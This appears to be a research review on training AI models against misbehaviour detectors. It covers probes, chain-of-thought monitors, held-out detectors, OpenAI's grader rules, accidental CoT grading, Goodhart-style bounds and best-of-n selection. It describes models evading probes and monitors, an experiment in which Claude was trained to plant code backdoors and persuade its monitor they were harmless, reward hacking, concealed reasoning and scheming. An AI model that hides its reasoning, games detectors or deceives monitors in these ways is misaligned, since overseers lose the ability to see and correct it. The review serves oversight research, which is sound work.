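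Nanda does not claim that developers should start doing this with their most advanced models. He thinks the strongest worry is that it would make interpretability tools, which read a model's activations, unreliable for auditing finished models. But he doubts those tools are good enough yet to be worth protecting, since he does not trust any existing lie detector.

He argues that training against a probe could work, depending on what else the model can learn. Gradient descent generally finds whichever solution is easiest to learn. If the model can do well on a task by behaving as intended, the probe only has to be harder to defeat than the good behaviour is to learn. The probe has to be very robust when defeating it is the only way to do well. This resembles the earlier finding that easier coding problems reduced cheating.

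He is more worried about methods that keep retraining the probe, say every 100 steps. After training against a frozen probe, a developer can probably fit a new one to the finished model and use it as a test. Repeated retraining would probably suppress the misbehaviour more effectively, but it also pushes the model to become unreadable to probes in general.

Little is known about which way of training against a probe is less likely to make it unreliable. The developer can use the probe's score as part of the reward in RL, or can run gradient descent directly through the probe, which gives the exact direction in which to change the model's activations. Nanda thought RL was less likely to break the probe. A commenter on Nanda's post guessed that RL would be worse, because evasion learned that way would generalise to more probes, whereas the direct method would mostly break the one in use. In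 the coding environment of Wong and colleagues, RL changed the activations mainly in and near the layer that the probe read, which supports Nanda's view. But the policy also learned to write cheating answers that the probe already misjudged, and a newly fitted probe might misjudge those too.

Nanda expected practical difficulties to keep such methods out of frontier training for some time. A commenter replied that adding a probe to RL would take a few days. If the commenter is right, the research could affect real models sooner than Nanda expected.

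### What a held-out detector is for

In a reply to Nanda quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, Bronson Schoen stresses the importance of keeping a detector that wasn't used in training. He argues that activations produce the reasoning, which in turn produces the behaviour. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the reasoning, and one who trains on reasoning can still check the activations. But a developer who trains on activations and sees the misbehaviour vanish has nothing further upstream to check, and may only have taught the model to disguise its activations.

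Schoen also objects that AI companies tend to assume a useful technique is harmless until somebody shows that it leads models to hide things. He would be very worried by a method that seemed to solve reward hacking by training against an internal detector if no uncompromised detector was available to confirm that the method had worked.

Nanda replied that "held-out detector" can mean many things. If training makes linear probes fail, more complex probes may still work, and a probe for one concept may still work after a probe for another has failed. He agreed that finding out how often this happens is a high priority. They still disagree, mostly about what to do in the meantime, since Schoen wants evidence that a test still works before anyone relies on the method.

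*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tries to combine these views by proposing that developers collect many different detectors, train on some and reserve the rest for testing. The two groups should fail in different ways, so that misbehaviour missed by the training detectors is still likely to trigger the others. Detectors could differ in their inputs, underlying models or instructions. A second probe of the same kind, fitted to the same examples, might add little.

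The post is optimistic partly because of an Anthropic experiment that trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to insert subtle backdoors, or hidden weaknesses, into code without alerting a monitor. When the only monitor used in training saw just the final code, the model used its reasoning to devise more sophisticated backdoors. When the only monitor also saw the reasoning, the model used its reasoning to persuade the monitor that the backdoor was harmless. With both monitors, the model could not use its reasoning to improve its success rate without alerting the monitor that saw it. This suggests that different detectors can be much harder to evade together than separately. The evidence is limited because the model dates from early 2025, and a more capable one might have evaded both monitors.

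The post also favours alternatives to simply penalising detected misbehaviour. A judge could describe what went wrong in general terms, and the developer could train the model to reason about a principle that rules out the whole class of behaviour, including versions the detector would miss. This might reward evasion less than penalising each detected case would, but the post proposes it without an experiment comparing the two. It recommends such training more for reward hacking and careless work than for scheming, where a model deliberately and secretly works against its developers. If a developer catches a model scheming, the post generally advises against deploying it.

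The post suggests that with enough diversity, developers might train on all their detectors and still be much more likely to get good behaviour than hidden misbehaviour. Commenters objected strongly. One said that only a held-out test could show which outcome had occurred. Another saw no strong principled reason to train on behaviour but not on the CoT, but insisted that developers keep at least one test and never train on anything remotely similar to it. In reply, the author compared training to raising children, since parents do not usually withhold moral lessons to have something to test, but conceded that the analogy was imperfect. Parents can watch a child for years in situations that matter, whereas a developer may have to decide on a model before it has faced any.

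### OpenAI's rule for graders

OpenAI has adopted a version of this division. In September 2026, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run, and sets out initial guidelines that OpenAI expects to revise. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines include that automated graders, the models that help to set rewards, should not have access to a model's step-by-step reasoning, and that developers should tune graders to penalise models that exploit their training environments. The guidelines therefore allow training against detectors of bad behaviour, while keeping the reasoning as a source of evidence.

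The guidelines cover only RL, not supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate examples. OpenAI's deliberative alignment method trains models to imitate reasoning about its safety rules. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that this is probably harmless, because the examples teach the model to reason about the rules and give it little opportunity to discover ways to hide things. Schoen objects that OpenAI uses the method without having shown that it leaves the CoT informative.

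Following the rule in RL has also proved difficult. OpenAI built a system to detect accidental grading of reasoning and found that it had happened while training several released models. It reported no clear loss of monitorability (how well an observer can identify what a model is doing) but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it kept its policy of avoiding such grading. Similar accidents at Anthropic exposed reasoning to graders in 8% of RL episodes for three models, including Claude Opus 4.6.

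Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, assessed OpenAI's evidence in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. OpenAI had found that letting the graders see the reasoning made no easily measured difference to their scores, and that its measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. The reviewer said these findings removed about 80% of the extra concern that news of the accidental grading would otherwise have caused.

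The remaining concern is effects too rare for those measurements to detect. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the RL episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the model's reasoning mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of those, and the grader lowered the score each time, only 15 episodes in a million would be affected. (The review gives a figure ten times as high.) The model could still learn to stop mentioning such aims, while the rest of its reasoning and its monitorability score stayed the same. The reviewer thought there was perhaps a 3% chance that the training had suppressed concerning statements of this kind.

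Even then, the model's reasoning would probably still reveal a harmful action as the model carried it out. The developer would mainly lose early evidence about the model's aims. OpenAI also deliberately graded the reasoning in experiments, nearly all of which used more samples than the accidents had affected. The properties it examined did not change substantially, but they included things like how confident the reasoning sounded, and the reviewer notes that RL may affect rare admissions of bad aims at a very different rate.

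### Does a held-out detector stay informative?

A detector can lose accuracy even if it is never used in training. Suppose a policy misbehaves in 20% of its answers, and a held-out detector catches 90% of those with no false alarms, so it flags 18% of all answers. Training against a different detector reduces misbehaviour to 5% of answers, but the held-out detector now catches only 30% of those, so it flags 1.5% of all answers. A developer who assumes it still catches 90% will estimate the misbehaviour rate at 1.7%, a third of its true value, and so overestimate how much training improved behaviour.

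One cause is blind spots that judges share. In the coding environment, for example, evasion of one judge carried over to others. Another cause is spillover, in which training on one part of a model's output changes another part. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori et al., 2025) studies spillover, which is directly relevant to OpenAI's rule because it can happen when graders see only the final answer.

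In Schoen's chain from activations to behaviour, pressure on behaviour can also affect the reasoning that the developer hoped to keep as a test, for two general reasons. First, the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so a model that learns to write innocent-looking answers may also come to write innocent-looking reasoning. Second, the reasoning influences the answer, so if bland reasoning tends to lead to answers that the grader scores highly, RL will reinforce the reasoning along with the answer.

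Redwood Research considers it very plausible that spillover and fine-tuning on the outputs of earlier models each matter more than the small amount of accidental grading. Such fine-tuning may pass on any habits of concealment those models had. A company could follow the rule for graders perfectly and still end up with reasoning that reveals less than before.

OpenAI's assessment became less reassuring during 2026. In March, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that frontier models had little ability to control their written reasoning. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* examined how this ability changes with training, and how well models can reason without writing anything down. Better base models and some architecture changes improved unwritten reasoning, while RL and training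 on model-generated data could make models better at controlling what they write. OpenAI calls measures of both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more capable.

This can happen even if a developer never trains against a CoT detector, so a held-out detector also needs testing. A developer could test this directly by training models with known misbehaviour against one detector, then measuring how well each of the others still catches the misbehaviour that remains. Wong and colleagues did this for a few judges on one small model. OpenAI stated in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it evaluates the monitorability of its frontier models during training and before deployment. Those evaluations can detect a general decline, but they would probably miss the rare, selective silence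 that concerned Redwood Research.

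## When does optimising an imperfect detector still improve behaviour?

Developers who cannot be sure that any detector stays informative can still use several results that guarantee lowering the detector's score won't make behaviour worse. Each guarantee limits either the policies that training can reach or the amount of optimisation, and most require some knowledge of the detector's errors.

### Proxies that can never mislead

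Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) set the strictest standard in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy and a true reward "hackable" if some pair of policies is ranked in opposite orders under the two rewards. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy never lowers the true reward.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to its owner. If the robot is rewarded only for the attic and the bedroom, the reward is unhackable, meaning that the robot can't earn more by doing something the owner values less. This holds as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, with nothing in between. If the robot is rewarded only for the attic, the reward is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

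The robot in this example has only eight possible policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies can also choose actions at random, with any probabilities, a pair of rewards is unhackable only when one reward gives every policy the same value or both rank all policies identically.

Suppose a detector has no false alarms but misses one kind of misbehaviour. A change to the policy that lowers flagged misbehaviour by 1 percentage point and raises missed misbehaviour by 2 points improves the policy's score on the detector but makes its behaviour worse. Because a policy's average reward is linear in how often it takes each action, the same is true of a change of 0.001 and 0.002 points, so keeping the policy very close to its starting point doesn't rule the problem out. The theorem covers any set of policies that contains a small region around a starting point, including the set of all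 policies whose proxy reward is nearly optimal.

Optimising an imperfect detector can be safe when the developer chooses from a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any such list with at least two policies that behave differently, and any true reward, some useful proxy is unhackable even though it doesn't rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. Suppose three saved checkpoints have flag rates of 12%, 6% and 3%, and misbehave in 15%, 9% and 9% of answers. The two rates never rank a pair of checkpoints in opposite orders, so choosing the checkpoint with the lowest flag rate is safe. It would no longer be safe if the list included a fourth checkpoint with a flag rate of 2% and a misbehaviour rate of 11%, because the developer would choose that checkpoint over two that misbehave less.

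The theorem shows only that some suitable proxy exists, and the developer's detector may not be one. Checking whether it is requires measuring real misbehaviour at every checkpoint on the list, which is feasible for a dozen checkpoints but not for every policy that RL might pass through.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition may be too strict. It counts pairs of policies that training would never reach, and a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking in practice. Other researchers have therefore asked how far a developer can optimise a flawed proxy before the true reward might fall.

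### A stopping rule from geometry

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes each policy by its occupancy measure, a list of how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. Average reward is linear in this list, so every reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of lists. The lists that policies can achieve form a solid with flat faces.

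Let θ be the angle between the directions of the proxy and true rewards, ignoring any part of either reward that cannot affect how policies rank. Optimisation starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if θ is below 90°. When it reaches a face, it can only move along that face in whichever direction still raises the proxy, and this may lower the true reward.

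A developer who knows an upper bound on θ can work out when to stop. Let φ be the angle between the current direction of travel and the proxy's direction. The true reward's direction could be up to θ further away, so the true reward is certain to rise only if φ + θ is below 90°, or equivalently if cos φ > sin θ. Since the proxy's gain per unit of distance is cos φ times the length of the proxy's reward vector, the rule is to stop when:

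proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ × length of the proxy's reward vector

(The paper's pseudocode has this inequality the wrong way round, but its Corollary 1 is correct.)

The earlier model's answers are 80% honest (detector score 0.05), 19% flagged misbehaviour (0.95) and 1% misbehaviour that scores cleaner than honest answers (0.001). The angle between the detector's reward and the true reward is about 63°. Moving in the direction that lowers the score fastest removes the flagged misbehaviour and splits its 19 points between the other two kinds. Honest answers rise to 88.7% and clean-scoring misbehaviour to 11.3%, so total misbehaviour falls from 20% to 11.3%.

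From there, the only way to lower the score is to replace honest answers with misbehaviour that scores as clean. The gain per unit of distance drops to 5% of what it was, which is below sin 63° (0.89), so the rule stops training. Without the rule, training would continue until every answer misbehaved. A developer who wrongly believed that θ was below 2.6° would also have continued training.

Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that underestimating the angle θ can remove all protection. An overestimate is safe but stops training too soon. They suggest estimating θ from expert judgements or from the way the proxy was learned. θ would be hard to estimate for a language model because it depends on every output the model could produce, including kinds of misbehaviour that no one has seen yet.

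Tests of the rule used small simulated environments, including grids and randomly generated decision problems, with proxies at various distances from the true reward. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The rule prevented every such fall but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. That is a large loss when about four in five cases had no fall to prevent, so the rule suits tasks where a decline would be very harmful.

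### Correlation under the starting policy

The angle θ weights bizarre and ordinary outputs equally. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead uses the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward on outputs from the starting policy. A developer can estimate r from a labelled sample.

They also use a more forgiving definition of reward hacking, which requires that a policy optimised for a correlated proxy earn a lower true reward than the starting policy. One of their examples is a traffic simulation that uses average speed as a proxy for short commutes, and the two correlate well under ordinary driving. An optimised policy makes its cars block the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moves quickly while the cars behind them wait indefinitely. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the same definition and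 proves, under its own assumptions, that its repaired proxy is not hackable in this sense.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. If both gains are in units of each reward's standard deviation under the starting policy, then:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far the new policy π has moved from the starting policy π₀. It is the average of π(y)/π₀(y) − 1 over outputs y drawn from π.

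The bound follows from writing the proxy as r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a leftover part that is uncorrelated with the true reward under the starting policy. Changing how often each output appears can raise the leftover part's average by at most √χ², so any proxy gain beyond √(1 − r²) × √χ² must come from the true reward. The bound requires finite variances, so it does not cover the heaviest-tailed errors, such as those in the earlier numerical example from Majka and El-Mhamdi.

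For example, detector A catches 90% of misbehaviour and flags 5% of acceptable answers. If 20% of the starting policy's answers misbehave, A's flags correlate with real misbehaviour at 0.82. The table shows four policies that never trigger A but differ in how often they misbehave in ways it misses.

| Actual misbehaviour | KL divergence (nats) | χ² divergence | Most misbehaviour the bound allows |
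|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% (same as screening) | 0.25 | 0.28 | 8.9% |
| 10% | 0.31 | 0.57 | 15.1% |
| 20% | 0.50 | 1.84 | 31.9% |
| 50% | 1.40 | 11.8 | 89.9% |

All four policies have a flag rate of zero, but the bound guarantees an improvement only for the first two. For policies that never trigger A, the bound no longer guarantees an improvement once χ² exceeds 0.86. The bound is conservative, since a policy at that limit would actually misbehave in at most 13% of its answers.

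#### Why the measure of closeness matters

Developers normally limit KL divergence, which can stay low even when a policy makes a very rare output much more common. If a policy raises an answer's probability from one in a million to 1%, the KL divergence is only 0.08 nats, but χ² is about 100. KL depends on the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the starting one (π/π₀), while χ² depends on the ratio itself. A χ² penalty is therefore much stricter about outputs that the starting policy hardly ever produced, which are the outputs a detector is least tested on.

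This also makes χ² hard to measure. A few outputs with very large ratios can dominate the average, and a modest sample may contain none of them. A developer could then believe the bound guarantees an improvement when it does not.

For agents that act over many steps, the usual divergence penalty can miss important changes because it compares only the two policies' choices in each situation. Laidlaw and colleagues argue for comparing occupancy measures, which also reflect the situations each policy ends up in. In their simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step is close to the starting policy by the usual comparison, but the patient's glucose levels drift far outside the healthy range. They prove that almost no penalty based only on per-situation choices can support a bound like theirs. The two comparisons are equivalent when a chatbot gives a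 single response, but they can differ for coding agents.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested these penalties in five environments. Without a penalty, every optimised policy was worse than the starting one. In the diabetes simulation, the usual KL penalty did not beat the starting policy at any strength they tried. There, the χ² penalty on occupancy measures gave most of the improvement that training on the true reward gave.

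The advantage was small for a language model trained against a learned reward, with a larger reward model's score used as the true reward. Training without a penalty lowered the true reward from 16.4 to 9.2, while training with the best KL penalty raised it to 16.8 and with the best χ² penalty to 16.9. The researchers used the true reward to choose the strength of each penalty, so a developer without good labels should expect a smaller improvement.

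### Limiting selection in best-of-n

In best-of-n, the developer limits optimisation by choosing n. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show why this is a crude control. Let ε² be the proxy's average squared error on outputs from the starting policy. Best-of-n makes any output at most n times as likely as it was under that policy, so the average squared error on the selected outputs is at most nε². The average gap between the proxy and the truth on those outputs is therefore at most ε√n.

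In the three-kinds example, if the detector is wrong only about the 1% of answers that misbehave but score clean, ε is 0.1. The limit on the average gap is then 32 percentage points at n = 10 and 100 points, the largest gap possible, at n = 100. The actual misbehaviour rates are 9.6% and 63%.

The paper's main theorem bounds how far best-of-n can fall short of a good comparison policy. Up to constant factors, the bound is the sum of two terms. The first is proportional to 1/n and shrinks because more draws make it likelier that at least one candidate is good. The second is ε√n, which grows because selecting among more candidates exploits more of the proxy's errors. Ignoring logarithms, the bound is smallest when n is proportional to ε^(−2/3). Making the detector's ε eight times smaller therefore makes the best n four times larger, but the bound only four times smaller.

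Huang and colleagues also prove that in some cases best-of-n gets worse at about the rate ε√n, so this rate does not just come from imprecise analysis. If the starting policy gives reasonable probability to everything the comparison policy might produce, a well-chosen n does better, and the shortfall shrinks in proportion to ε. But best-of-n still gets worse if n is too large.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the number of draws from the strength of selection. It gives each output the weight:

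max(0, (proxy reward − λ) / β)

The developer chooses β, and the program sets λ so that the weights average 1 over the starting policy. It then draws outputs one at a time and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. More draws bring the result closer to the intended distribution but don't make the selection stronger.

The table applies this to the three-kinds example, taking the proxy reward as 1 minus the detector's score.

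| β | Misbehaviour rate with many draws |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% |
| 0.01 | 6.1% |
| below 0.0005 | 100% |

With β at 0.5, the misbehaviour rate stays close to the 1.2% that screening achieves, however many answers the developer draws. With a very small β, the method fails as best-of-n does. Huang and colleagues prove that the best choice of β makes the shortfall proportional to ε, which no method can improve on in general. However, choosing that β requires knowing ε and how well the starting policy covers good answers, and the developer may know neither. In their experiments on school mathematics problems, best-of-n first raised and then lowered accuracy, while accuracy with their method levelled off.

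*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* describes another way to soften selection. Soft best-of-n draws n candidates and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(λ × proxy reward), where the developer chooses λ. At λ = 0 every candidate has the same chance, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. As n grows with λ fixed, it approaches the exponential reweighting used in earlier examples, which at its best setting left 1.8% misbehaviour in the three-kinds case. The paper also describes Best-of-Poisson, which randomly varies the number of candidates around a chosen average and comes very close to the best possible trade-off between proxy reward and KL divergence.

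The paper proposes an algorithm, HedgeTune, for choosing the setting. It takes a sample of outputs with both proxy and true rewards, calculates how the average true reward changes with the setting, and looks for the point where that average stops rising. The algorithm relies on a theorem that, for any bounded true reward, the average either always moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once.

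As printed, the theorem is false. Suppose the 20% of answers with the worst detector scores all misbehave, and so do those that score cleaner than 90% of answers but not in the cleanest 5%. All the others are honest. The misbehaviour rate under best-of-n is then 0.2ⁿ + 0.95ⁿ − 0.9ⁿ:

| n | 1 | 2 | 5 | 13 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour rate | 25% | 13% | 18% | 26% | 7% | 0.6% |

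The rate falls, rises and falls again, so an algorithm that searches for a single turning point could settle near n = 13, the worst choice in the table, or near n = 2, which is far from the best. For best-of-n, the theorem's conclusion holds if true quality rises and then falls only once as detector scores get cleaner. A developer would have to check that condition.

HedgeTune can be useful where that condition holds. In a simulation with 60,000 responses to one prompt, the proxy matched the true reward except among the top-scoring responses, where higher scores meant lower quality. Even when this affected only the top 5%, a well-tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached roughly 50. But tuning requires labels for the kind of outputs that strong selection picks. A random sample of 1,000 outputs includes only about ten from the 1% that the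 detector scores as cleanest, so a developer who plans to use n = 100 should label outputs that best-of-100 has selected.

### Looking for conflict before training

The methods above all require measuring a detector's errors. Kaufmann et al. (2026), in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict*, propose a more qualitative check that a developer can make before training. Their framework applies to rewards with two parts, one that depends on a model's final output and one on its chain of thought.

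The developer asks how the reasoning that helps the model earn the output reward would score under the reasoning reward. If it would also score well, the two rewards are aligned, and the framework predicts that the reasoning will become easier to monitor. If the rewards are largely unrelated, they are orthogonal, and monitoring should be unaffected. If that reasoning would lose reward for its content, the rewards are in conflict, and the model has a reason to hide that content. Kaufmann and colleagues classified RL environments this way before training language models in them. As they predicted, training with in-conflict rewards made the models' reasoning harder to monitor.

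In the earlier experiment by Baker and colleagues, a monitor penalised reasoning that revealed hacks, which is a natural example of conflict. Rewarding a model for reasoning in a particular language would probably be close to orthogonal, since it can plan the same hack in any language.

Training against a detector that reads outputs may improve behaviour on some prompts but not others in the same run. By the earlier incentive inequality, the task reward favours misbehaviour on problems that the model rarely solves honestly, while the detector penalises it. The developer can find these problems by measuring solve rates before training. But removing them doesn't show how much evasion will remain, so the developer still has to check the trained model for it.

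### Checking the outputs that pass

The detector's flag rate is not enough for that check. If b is the share of outputs that misbehave, the flag rate is:

b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR

Training can change all three quantities, and the developer observes only the total. Suppose detector A's flag rate falls from 22% to 7%. The table shows two possible explanations, both with its false positive rate still at 5%.

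| | Before training | After: better behaviour | After: evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs that misbehave | 20% | 2.4% | 20% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 90% | 15% |
| Flag rate | 22% | 7% | 7% |
| Misbehaviour among outputs that pass | 2.6% | 0.3% | 18.3% |
| Expected cases in 300 passing outputs | 8 | 1 | 55 |

The two trained models have the same flag rate, but labelling a random sample of the outputs that pass the detector would easily distinguish them. The developer can do this at several checkpoints, for example at the start, every 100 steps and at the end. If the flag rate falls while the share of misbehaviour among passing outputs rises, the detector is missing more misbehaviour, and the developer should stop training or return to an earlier checkpoint.

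Suppose the labellers find no misbehaviour in 300 passing outputs. If the true rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At p = 1% the chance is 4.9%, so the developer can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. Finding no cases in a sample of n gives a 95% upper limit of roughly 3/n. Finding one case in the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and finding two raises it to 2.1%.

This 1% limit applies only to outputs that pass the detector. If 93% of outputs pass, undetected misbehaviour makes up at most 0.93% of all outputs. The developer has to label a separate sample of flagged outputs to estimate how much misbehaviour they contain. A 1% limit may be too high for serious misbehaviour, since it would allow up to 10,000 cases in a million passing outputs. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the developer would have to label about 3,000 passing outputs and find no misbehaviour.

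Checking more than once requires larger samples. With five checkpoints, a developer who wants 95% confidence that all five limits hold needs 99% confidence in each, which takes 459 clean labels per checkpoint instead of 300. If the developer uses the samples to choose the best checkpoint, that checkpoint's result will tend to be partly luck, so the developer needs a fresh sample from it before relying on the figure.

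The labels must also be more reliable than the detector. If labellers recognise only 80% of the misbehaviour they read, finding none in 300 outputs puts the upper limit on the misbehaviour rate at 1.2% rather than 1%. If training has taught the model to write lies that people also miss, the labellers' detection rate may have fallen since it was last measured. Running the real tests avoids this problem for test overwriting, but for lies the developer needs both prompts like those the model will receive in use and labellers who can check the facts independently.
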